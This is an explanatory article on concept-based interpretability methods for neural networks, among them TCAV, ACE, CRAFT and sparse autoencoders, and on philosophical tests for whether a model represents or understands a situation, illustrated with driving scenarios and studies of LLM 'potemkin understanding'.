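# Concept-based explanations of AI models: what they show about internal representations and about understanding

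## How concept-based explanations are made

Concept-based explanations describe what happens inside a neural network in terms people already have words for, such as fur, stripes, a police logo or a vehicle slowing to a stop. The network computes with long lists of numbers to which no engineer assigns a meaning. A concept-based method looks for a correspondence between some of these numbers and a property a person would recognise. It often presents the result as a row of pictures or text passages that produce similar numbers inside the network. Researchers developed many of these methods on image classifiers from about 2017 onwards, and now apply related ones to language models.

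Part of the motive for concept-based explanations is practical. A classifier can label nearly all its test pictures correctly by relying on a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't what makes it right. Accuracy figures won't reveal this, but knowing which concepts the classifier responds to might. People who judge whether AI systems are safe would like to have the same knowledge about much larger systems.

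### Layers, activations and heatmaps

A neural network processes its input in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the one before and turns it into a new list. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a toy layer of three neurons that receives the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, learned in training. It multiplies each incoming number by the corresponding weight and adds the results to get 0.666. The other two neurons do the same with their own weights and get 1.574 and −3.018. A common rule then replaces negative values with zero, so the layer passes on roughly (0.67, 1.57, 0).

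The outputs of a layer's neurons are its activations, and the full list of them is its activation vector. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons. Each input becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and inputs that are similar in ways the network uses tend to be close together. In convolutional networks, a standard design for images, a "unit" is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image, producing a map of activations instead of a single number. The last layer gives one score for each possible answer.

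The older way to explain such a network is the heatmap, or saliency map. In its simplest form, it shows how much the score for "zebra" would change if each pixel changed slightly. This locates the influential region but doesn't show what the network detected there. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a picture of an astronaut on the moon that a widely used classifier labelled "shovel". A heatmap marks the pixels that mattered, but only the paper's concept-based method suggests how the mistake came about. It identified two concepts, which the researchers interpreted as "dirt", common in pictures of the class "shovel", and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow from a driveway.

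Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measured how much people learn from heatmaps in a case where the researchers knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each had relied on the image or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps for two of the networks and rated how important the image and the caption were. The workers correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. They saw only two types of heatmap, so the study shows a weakness of heatmaps but does not measure how well people understand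 concept-based explanations.

Concept-based explanations draw on how people think. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) write in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that people loosely relate concepts to groupings of similar examples. One can therefore define a concept by collecting examples that share it instead of writing a definition. Kim and colleagues suggest defining "curly" by a set of hairstyles and texture images. A concept defined this way applies to a whole class of pictures, whereas a heatmap explains a single picture.

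Researchers use the word "concept" to mean several things. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of work from 2017 to July 2023, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) sort concepts by origin. A person may choose a concept in advance, such as "beak" for bird recognition, or an algorithm may find a cluster of inputs that the network represents similarly. Some models store prototypes, which are typical training cases or parts of them, and compare each new input with these. Other models take their concepts from written descriptions of the classes. Poeta and colleagues also distinguish post-hoc methods, which analyse a trained network, from models with concepts built in.

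### Matching units to labelled image regions

The most direct post-hoc approach asks of each unit whether it responds to something that has a name. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, first assembled a data set called Broden, in which people had outlined or tagged objects, object parts, scenes, materials and textures, with colour names added automatically. They ran all the pictures through a network and recorded the activation map of every unit. For each unit they found the value that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions, enlarged the map to the size of the picture and kept the region above that value. The final step compares this region with the labelled region for every concept, by a measure called intersection over union (IoU):

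IoU = (pixels in both regions) ÷ (pixels in at least one of them), with both counts summed over the data set.

Suppose a unit's regions cover 100 pixels, the regions labelled "dog" cover 200, and 60 pixels lie in both. Then 240 pixels lie in at least one, and the intersection over union (IoU) is 60/240 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they keep the one with the highest IoU.

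A score of 0.04 is a low threshold, because two regions of equal size reach it when about 8% of each overlaps the other. On the project's web page, Bau and colleagues show units that score 0.216 for "dog" and 0.293 for "train", so even the displayed examples are far from a full match. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes this a central objection, and adds that only a small fraction of units in the study's most interpretable network passes even 4%. Some of the shortfall comes from limiting a unit's region to 0.5% of positions. Such a region can score at most about 0.1 for a concept that fills 5% of the same pictures, however well it is placed. Bau and colleagues also found that a different threshold changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks much the same, which makes the method more trustworthy for comparing networks than for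 confirming any one label.

They also checked the labels against human judgement. In the last convolutional layer of one network, for units on which human raters could agree, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels as descriptive, against 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. One reason for the gap is that Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early layers pick up. In a middle layer, the method labelled a unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". The activations come from the network, but the method can only describe them with concepts from a list that people supplied. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe a later variant that uses a model trained on images and captions to match a unit's most activating pictures with words from a set of 20,000 common English words.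 This widens the vocabulary but makes the labels depend on a second network.

In another experiment, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of a layer of 256 units, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The alignment of concepts with single units is therefore a product of training, since arbitrary mixtures show it less. But the rotation destroys no information, and a network that reverses it in the next step classifies exactly as before, so a concept without a unit of its own may still be present, spread over many units.

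Conversely, a single unit can appear to respond to several unrelated things, in which case it is called polysemantic. Bau and colleagues show one unit that responds to white ellipsoids and to jets. They class it as a generalisation, along with a unit for horses and dogs, though it is harder to say what white ellipsoids and jets have in common. Lee and colleagues report that later work represented concepts better with weighted combinations of filters than with single filters. A weighted combination of units is a direction in activation space.

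### Training a probe on positive and negative examples

Kim and colleagues look for directions in a network's activations that correspond to concepts. They use a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict whether a concept is present. An analyst interested in stripes collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures for contrast. The analyst picks a layer, runs both sets through the network up to that layer and keeps the activation vectors. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of vectors. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the striped pictures. The procedure does not change the network, and for one class, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough.

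The probe's accuracy on new pictures indicates whether the layer carries information about the concept. Kim and colleagues found that probes for colours did well at every layer, while probes for objects and people improved towards the later ones. The result therefore depends on which layer the analyst chooses, and also on the two sets of pictures the analyst chooses. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their closeness to a direction learned from photographs of chief executives, pinstripes ranked highest. The probe had detected something the photographs had in common, probably suits and ties, rather than what "chief executive" means.

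The negative examples also matter, because a direction that separates stripes from random photographs may differ from one that separates stripes from dots and meshes. Kim and colleagues use the second kind, called a "relative" CAV, to compare related textures.

Researchers also use probes on language models, often with more than two classes, to test for sentence length, tense or parts of speech. The probe is always separate from the network, and Lee and colleagues repeat the standard warning that the network may not use the information the probe finds. How reliably a probe shows that the information is even present is a separate question.

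### The TCAV score

To connect a concept direction with the network's answers, Kim and colleagues devised a procedure called Testing with CAVs (TCAV). Write *a* for the activation vector that an input produces at the chosen layer, *h*(*a*) for the score that the rest of the network computes from it for some class, and *v* for the concept direction, scaled to length 1. The gradient ∇*h*(*a*) lists how fast the class score rises as each activation increases. The sensitivity of the class to the concept, for this input, is the dot product

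S = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*.

It gives the rate at which the class score changes when one nudges the activations a tiny step in the direction of the concept. The TCAV score collects these sensitivities over all inputs of a class:

TCAV score = (number of inputs in the class with S > 0) ÷ (number of inputs in the class).

Take a layer with two neurons and let the "stripes" direction be (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Three zebra pictures have the gradients (2, −1), (−1, 0.5) and (1, 1). The sensitivities are

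- 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4
- −1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.2
- 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4

A small shift towards stripes would raise the "zebra" score for two of the three zebra pictures, so the score for stripes is 2/3.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, read values near 1 as a mostly positive influence of the concept, values near 0.5 as neutral and values near 0 as mostly negative. But a value near 0 can also come from sensitivities of exactly zero, which count as "not positive". The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, not its size. If the third gradient were (0.01, 0.01), its sensitivity would be 0.014 instead of 1.4 and the score would still be 2/3. If the second sensitivity rose from just below zero to just above it, the score would jump to 1. Schnoor and colleagues show that for a concept with little influence this makes the result unstable from one run to the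 next, and that adding examples does not fix the problem. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about half.

*Best of both worlds* (2021) points out that a large sensitivity means the gradient lines up with the concept direction, but does not show how much that direction contributed to the decision. Stripes may already have made a network so sure of "zebra" that a few more would make no difference. The gradient and the sensitivity are then small, even though the stripes determined the decision.

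Even a random collection of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They train the probe repeatedly, typically 500 times, against different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. The test removed a spurious high score for "dotted" on zebras. Most of the remaining results were unsurprising, such as the relevance of red to fire engines and of stripes to zebras. Some were unwelcome, such as the relevance of the concept "female" to the class "apron".

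The evidence that TCAV scores track something real comes from the captioned pictures of cabs and cucumbers, where the scores for "image" and "caption" closely matched what the networks had relied on, as judged by their accuracy without captions. A medical case is suggestive but not conclusive. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade scored fairly high for grade 1, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight. In both cases, the analyst had to think of the concept before testing for it.

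### Finding concepts without labels

People can only test the concepts they think of, and they may miss the ones that matter. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) instead built ACE, a method that finds candidate concepts using the network's own measure of similarity. They applied it to a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

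1. Take 50 pictures of one class, say police vans, and cut each into patches at three levels of detail (15, 50 and 80 patches), so as to catch textures, parts and whole objects.
2. Enlarge every patch to the size of a full picture, feed it to the classifier and record the activation vector at one layer.
3. Group patches whose vectors lie close together, and discard those that fit no group well.
4. Treat each group as a set of examples of one concept and compute its TCAV score for the class.

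The person supplies the pictures and chooses the settings, including the layer, then looks at the resulting groups and names them. Thirty participants found the groups coherent. When asked to pick the odd one out of six patches, they were right 99% of the time, slightly more often than for groups that people had labelled by hand. They agreed less on what to call the groups. On average, 56% of participants described a group with the most frequent word or a synonym of it.

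In ACE's best-known finding, the most important concept for the basketball class was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48 of them. They also checked the concepts' importance by removing the patches that belonged to the top five. The classifier then misclassified more than 80% of the pictures it had previously got right.

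ACE puts each patch in a single group, whereas CRAFT, the method used to interpret the astronaut picture, describes each patch as a mixture of concepts. It does this by factorisation. Fel and colleagues take all the pictures that the network assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, because they want to explain the network and not the labels. They cut random patches from these pictures and stack the patches' activation vectors as the rows of a table A. An algorithm then searches for two smaller tables, U and W, that contain no negative numbers and whose product UWᵀ is as close to A as possible. Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U records how much of every concept one patch contains. For example, if two of the directions were (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), a patch with the activation vector (2, 3, 1) would contain two units of the first concept and one of the second. Because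 the tables contain no negative numbers, concepts can't cancel each other out, which tends to give parts that people can recognise.

Fel and colleagues write that, for the class "chain saw", the directions seemed to stand for the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. These names are tentative because a person chose them by looking at the crops with the highest values.

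CRAFT also differs in that it can look for concepts in more than one layer. Late layers merge everything that belongs to one class, so a direction found there may mix several concepts. When a concept looks muddled, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer, where the parts may still be separate. It ranks concepts using Sobol indices, which are statistical estimates of how much of the variation in the output comes from varying one concept, alone or together with others. It doesn't use gradients for this because they are noisy in deep networks.

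A list of important concepts can still omit the decisive one. Yeh and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, which divides the accuracy achievable from the concept values alone by the accuracy of the full network, after subtracting the accuracy of guessing from both. If guessing gives 10%, the network 90% and the concepts alone 70%, the score is 60/80 = 0.75. They also construct a model whose answer depends on whether the number of "yes" values among its inputs is odd. If even one of those values is missing, the score falls to zero, because the remaining values give no better accuracy than guessing.

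### Sparse autoencoders

Fel (2024) argues in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, that the extraction step in methods like these is always a form of dictionary learning. Dictionary learning looks for a set of directions, called the dictionary, that can be combined to rebuild every activation vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a second neural network and a much larger dictionary, and has become a common tool for language models.

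An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector *a* from the model under study and computes a long list of non-negative numbers *z*, one for each entry of the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its number and adds everything up to give a copy *â* of the original vector. A typical training objective is to make

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … )

as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises the use of many entries at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. After training, a handful of entries out of many thousands suffice to rebuild most vectors reasonably well. The directions in the dictionary are the SAE's features.

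CRAFT looks for far fewer directions than the layer has neurons, while an SAE usually looks for far more because neurons can be polysemantic. A model with more concepts to represent than neurons can give each concept its own direction and let the directions overlap slightly. Each neuron then takes part in representing many concepts, but each direction may represent only one. This is a hypothesis about how models store information, and the SAE's penalty on active entries builds it into the search.

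The SAE is trained without concept labels, so its features have no names. To name a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the SAE and collect the passages on which the feature has its highest values, called its exemplars. A person, or often another language model, reads them and writes a short description, such as "text in German". The activations come from the model, but people choose the layer, the text, the size of the dictionary and λ, and the description's wording comes entirely from the person or software that writes it. The way exemplars are selected affects how a reader interprets them, and researchers need to test separately whether the description also fits the feature's weaker activations.

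### Building the concepts in

Researchers can also build a network that has to use concepts, instead of searching for concepts in a finished one. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a concept bottleneck model as two functions applied in sequence, *h*(*x*) = *f*(*g*(*x*)). The first, *g*, turns a picture into values for a fixed list of concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape. The second, *f*, names the species from those values alone. People must supply the list and, in the basic version, label the training pictures for every concept, which takes a lot of work. Lee and colleagues mention later versions that draw the list from a knowledge base or a language model and score the concepts with an image-and-text model.

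The two parts, *g* and *f*, can be trained separately or together. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a separate scheme in which *f* is trained on the true concept values and receives *g*'s estimates only when the model is in use. Joint training uses a single objective that rewards both correct concepts and correct final answers, and whoever trains the model must choose how much weight to give each.

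The design is attractive because users can correct it. If the model has misjudged a concept, an expert can overwrite the value and *f* recomputes the answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), correcting two concepts in a task on knee X-rays cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In the same experiments, corrections could fail when joint training put too little weight on the concepts. Models with similar accuracy on both concepts and final answers also differed in how much they gained from correction. A slot labelled "wing colour" influences the answer, because everything passes through the slots, but it may also carry other information.

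### Encoding, use and understanding

In a driving system, the meaning of "recognises" can matter a great deal. Suppose an explanation links a direction in the system's activations to "stopped vehicle ahead" and illustrates this with a dozen fitting pictures. A reader might conclude any of three things.

- **The model encodes the concept.** Its activations contain information about whether a stopped vehicle is ahead. Schnoor and colleagues take the accuracy of the probe as the evidence for this, and a matching unit or SAE feature is evidence of the same type.
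- **The model uses the concept.** The encoded information makes a difference to what the system does, for example to whether it brakes. TCAV sensitivities speak to this, though only for infinitely small nudges. A more direct test is an intervention, in which one removes or adds the direction and observes the output.
- **The model understands the situation.** It represents which vehicle has stopped, whether that vehicle stands in the lane or beside it and what will happen if nobody brakes, and it acts on this reliably when the details change. What would count as showing that is partly a philosophical question.

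Understanding in this sense requires both encoding and use, but neither is enough. To show this gap, Ghorbani and colleagues took patches of the four most important concepts for a class and scattered them at random over a blank picture, without regard to how the parts belong together. For 20 of the 100 classes, the classifier still chose that class more than 80% of the time. For example, it classified loose pieces of basketball jersey as "basketball", with no player, court or game in the picture.

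## What it would take to show that a model understands a situation

The classifier that labels scattered pieces of jersey "basketball" has learned something about jerseys and uses it, but few people would say it understands a picture of a game. To explain what it lacks, we first need a standard for when a network represents a property, and then an account of what understanding adds to representation.

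### When a network represents a property

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns ideas from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests for language models. The tests divide a model at one layer. The earlier layers turn an input into an activation vector, and the later layers turn that vector into an output. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that these activations represent a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

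A probe tests whether a model's activations carry information about a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. The amount of information is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If singular and plural nouns are equally common, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. The probe's expected loss, a standard measure of how far its predictions are from the truth, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so an expected loss of 0.2 bits means that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits. A high loss is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a better probe might find it.

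To test whether a model uses information about a property, one changes the activation vector in a way that lowers probes' confidence about that property without changing the results of probes for other properties. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse in the expected way. Harding gives the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" with 99% of its probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If the change has removed the information about number, the split should move to about 50–50. If the model instead puts 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", its performance has also dropped, but the intervention has damaged tense and left number intact. Nobody can check every other property, so Harding treats the test as an ideal that real experiments approximate. *Use and usability* (2026) applies a similar requirement to brains, where information in a convenient format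 may not count as a representation if no other part of the system receives it.

Unlike mere information, a representation can be wrong. A rock and a thermometer both convey information, but *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) observes that it is natural to give only the thermometer the function of representing temperature. Something with that function can get the temperature wrong. In Harding's framework, the task determines what counts as wrong. Suppose that BERT, an early language model, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its activations encode "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can shift the activations towards "noun", leave the rest unchanged and rerun the later layers. If the model now rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the misrepresentation helps to explain the mistake.

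Some philosophers would drop this criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant given its own requirements for beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves it out, and objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes general claims about a model harder to support. Harding calls the criteria building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. The third criterion is still useful to engineers working on a driving system. A system that has no representation of cyclists may cause the same accident as one that represents a moving cyclist as stopped, but the two would need different repairs.

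### Three tiers of understanding

A system could meet all three criteria for "cyclist" and still understand little about a junction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from the common philosophical view that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. It distinguishes three tiers of understanding by what the model connects.

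Conceptual understanding involves connecting the different appearances of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found an SAE feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and that is most active only when the bridge is present. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what physical form it had, the model answered that it was the bridge. The feature therefore carries information and can affect the output. To explain how a feature can be in error, Beckmann and Queloz draw on philosophers who argue that training gives internal states functions, as natural selection does in animals, so that a feature can be active when it shouldn't be.

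State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts. Some facts are fixed, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. Others change while the model is working, and the model has to update its representation of them. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the current board position from the model's activations. Traffic also changes, but it has far more possible states than a board of 64 squares.

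In principled understanding, the model has found a rule that connects many facts. The clearest example is a small network that researchers trained on addition modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112, so that 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network first memorised the training sums and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to represent numbers as rotations. Moving 55 steps around a circle of 113 steps and then another 71 ends at 13, because a full turn returns to 0. The network did this on several circles at different speeds and combined the results, because on a single circle the answers 12 and 14 score almost as high as 13. Unlike a table of memorised sums, this method also works for sums that were not in the training data.

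A row of examples for "stopped vehicle" is evidence about the first tier. Showing that a system understands the junction in front of it takes evidence about the second tier, and perhaps the third if the system has to anticipate what happens next.

### Concepts that are false or have no effect

The reader also has to understand the explanation. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, use psychological research on how people ordinarily explain actions. Their example is an invented accident. Debris covers a self-driving car's camera, the software misreads a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and the car drives at 50. It hits a bump that nobody could see, leaves the road and crashes into a wall.

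A full explanation of the crash includes what the software represented (a limit of 50), what caused this representation (the sign, the camera and the debris), and any causes that bypassed the software, such as the bump. It also compares the crash with a hypothetical case in which the camera was clean and the car drove at 20.

Concept-based explanations describe a model's representation but omit much else, so readers guess the rest. For example, they may assume that the concept is present in the scene. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels a picture of a cat "carnivore", with the explanation that it detected whiskers. The picture does show whiskers, so the reader assumes that these caused the detection. But the network may have responded to long blades of grass in the background, in which case it will also detect whiskers in pictures of grass without a cat. In the accident,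 the explanation "50 km/h sign" would accurately describe the software's representation even though the road had no such sign.

A probe doesn't show what the model would have done without the detected concept, so readers are guessing if they infer that the concept caused the decision. Readers may also assume the wrong comparison, since "striped fur" could mean striped rather than plain or striped rather than dotted.

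Jacovi and colleagues work from invented cases and earlier psychology research, so they identify mistakes readers could make but don't measure how often readers make them. They also set a lenient standard, counting an explanation as successful if the reader's picture of the system fits its further behaviour. They regard faithfulness as helpful but not necessary. That may be enough for everyday use, but in a safety assessment, a wrong picture can fit all the behaviour seen so far because nobody has tested the case in which it fails.

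### What a list of concepts leaves out

Suppose every detected concept is true of the scene and the system uses all of them. The list can still fail to describe the situation. In scene A, a cyclist is moving across the lane ahead and a car is stopped at the kerb. In scene B, the cyclist is stopped at the kerb and the car is moving along ahead at normal speed. The system should brake in A and drive on in B. An explanation that lists the concepts present gives the same result for both:

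{cyclist, car, moving, stopped}

Scenes A and B produce the same list, so any rule that chooses an action from the list alone must choose the same action in both. It brakes in both scenes or in neither, so it gets one of them wrong. The list lacks binding, the information about which property belongs to which thing. A system that reliably acts correctly in both scenes must be using something that isn't on the list.

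It doesn't follow that a model with this explanation lacks the binding. Take a layer with four neurons, which respond to a moving cyclist, a stopped cyclist, a moving car and a stopped car, in that order. Scene A produces the activation vector (1, 0, 0, 1) and scene B produces (0, 1, 1, 0). An analyst who looks for four separate concepts could find these directions:

| Concept | Direction | Value in scene A | Value in scene B |
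|---|---|---|---|
| cyclist | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| car | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| moving | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| stopped | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

All eight values are correct, but they do not distinguish the scenes. The later layers can easily do so, for instance by triggering braking whenever the first neuron is active. The directions the analyst chose leave out this difference. The problem is worse for a concept bottleneck model with the same four slots, because if the slots hold only these values, the model itself can't distinguish A from B.

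Adding "moving cyclist" to the vocabulary distinguishes this pair of scenes, but the number of combined labels grows quickly. Ten kinds of road user and ten states already make a hundred combinations. The combined labels also don't show which of two cyclists, one moving and one stopped, is in the lane. At some point an explanation has to describe relations directly.

Harding's criteria can also cover relations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies them to a network that compares pairs of things, such as faces that may or may not show the same expression. Part of the network carries the information that two faces match, and the network needs this information to answer correctly. If that part represents two different expressions as the same, the misrepresentation helps explain the wrong answer. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that some attention heads, the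 components of language models that move information between words, bind properties to the objects they describe. Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks encode relations, and researchers have read some relations from activations in artificial worlds whose true state they knew.

### How much one displayed concept should change a belief

A displayed concept is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because systems without understanding may display it too. An invented calculation shows how this works. An assessor thinks it equally likely that a driving system understands a type of situation and that it doesn't, so the prior probability is 0.5. If the system understands, the explanation will display the relevant concept with probability 0.95. If it doesn't, the probability is still 0.80. By Bayes' rule, the probability of understanding after the assessor sees the concept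 is

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 0.54.

If the concept fails to appear, it is

(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.025 ÷ 0.125 = 0.20.

The concept's presence raises the assessor's belief only slightly, multiplying the odds by about 1.19, while its absence lowers that belief a lot, dividing the odds by 4.

This asymmetry depends on two assumptions. The first is that the concept is common even in systems that don't understand the situation. This is plausible for "cyclist", since a network can learn to detect cyclists without learning how they behave. The second is that the method rarely misses the concept in a system that does understand. This can easily fail, because an analyst may search the wrong layer or have no word for the way the system divides up traffic. If the probability of finding the concept is instead 0.50 with understanding and 0.42 without,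 finding it still raises the belief to 0.54, but not finding it lowers the belief only to 0.46.

The asymmetry can also reverse. Let *p* be the probability of seeing the concept if the system understands and *q* the probability if it doesn't, with *p* larger than *q*. Presence is stronger evidence than absence exactly when *p* + *q* is less than 1, that is, when the concept is rare overall. With *p* = 0.20 and *q* = 0.05, seeing the concept raises the belief that the system understands from 0.5 to 0.80, and not seeing it lowers that belief only to 0.46. A direction for "cyclist about to swerve around the parked car" might be an example, because few systems would have it by accident and a system that understands might well represent the same thing in another form.

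Displaying more concepts strengthens the evidence only to the extent that they are independent. Ten independent concepts with the original probabilities would raise the belief to about 0.85. If all ten appear because the network is good at recognising objects, the other nine add little to the first. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has a collection of systems known to understand traffic from which to estimate them.

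### Behaviour, mechanism and the word itself

The calculation treats understanding as something a system has or lacks, but people disagree about what understanding is. On one view, it is reliable behaviour. People credit each other with understanding because of what they say and do, without inspecting anyone's brain, and it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. A system that copes with swapped scenes, bad weather and unfamiliar vehicles would then understand traffic, regardless of what a probe finds inside it.

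The classic objection to judging understanding by behaviour is a 1981 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. He imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that seems intelligent but understands nothing, because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. A defender of the behavioural view can answer that no real table could cover the endless variety of situations in traffic or conversation, so success on enough varied cases rules out a lookup table. That leaves open which cases are enough, and exams designed for people may be a poor guide.

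Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why such exams work for people. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few questions are enough to expose a mistake. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will both define it wrongly and write it wrongly. The paper calls a smallest set of questions that exposes every human misunderstanding of a concept a keystone. Anyone who answers a keystone correctly and could only misunderstand in human ways must have the concept entirely right. A model might misunderstand in other ways, so it could pass the keystone and still misapply the concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the legend.

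"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using the definition of each concept as the keystone test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model gave a correct definition, it then had to classify examples, write new ones under given constraints, and edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for writing and editing. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to produce a rhyme that fitted it, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

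Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification so that guessing, which is wrong half the time in a yes-or-no task, would score 1. A value of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5% of the answers were wrong. The figures for writing and editing appear to be plain error rates.

A LessWrong post, *Let’s look at another “LLMs lack true understanding” paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the results and that there is no human baseline. It goes too far in halving all three figures, since the paper mentions the adjustment only for tasks where guessing gives 50%. The missing baseline is the more serious problem, because the argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues support this assumption with examples of mistakes that they think no such person would make, but they didn't test anyone. The post still treats the results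 as some evidence that the models generalise badly, and its guess is that people would not fail 20–30% of the time.

Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether models contradicted themselves. They asked a model for an example or non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query to classify what it had written. The average incoherence score, which is again double the error rate, was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. In an automated test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and graded the answers. The score, also doubled, was 0.62, so the grade was not the expected one in about 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But a model can get a question wrong for reasons unrelated to the concept,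 such as an arithmetic error.

The two scores also rank the models differently. GPT-4o had the highest incoherence score (0.64) but did better than average on the automated test (0.46), while Gemini 2.0 had a low incoherence score (0.09) but did worst on the automated test (0.86). The two scores are therefore very unlikely to measure a single quantity called understanding. The study examined only outputs, so its conclusion that the models' internal representations conflict is an inference. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for later ones. Regardless of those rates, a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding if systems that can't use the concept often produce one too.

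Others hold that understanding requires the right internal mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz give the main reason, which is that a model may pass a wide range of tests by using either a compact rule or many shortcuts, and only the rule can be trusted in new conditions. They describe language models as a "motley mix" of both, working in parallel. In one experiment they cite, researchers found a mechanism in a language model that handles the form of logical arguments correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the content can overpower it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd, such as that all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions. So finding a good mechanism isn't enough either, because it may not determine the answer in a given case.

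It is also unclear which mechanisms count as understanding. To add 36 and 59, the model Claude 3.5 estimates the sum at about 92, calculates the final digits separately, and combines the results to get 95. This is not how addition is usually taught, but it works, and people use shortcuts too. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can override their shortcuts and look for simpler principles, which the models they discuss do much less, if at all.

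A third group doubts that the word "understanding" adds anything to a list of capacities. A similar doubt exists in neuroscience. *Commentary on Favela and Machery, "Investigating the concept of representation"* considers the possibility that scientists don't care whether brain activity has content that could be wrong, and concludes that, if so, they should stop talking about representation. Applied to driving, the proposal would be to replace "understands junctions" with a list of capacities that an assessor can test, such as how often the system yields to moving cyclists in daylight and in rain.

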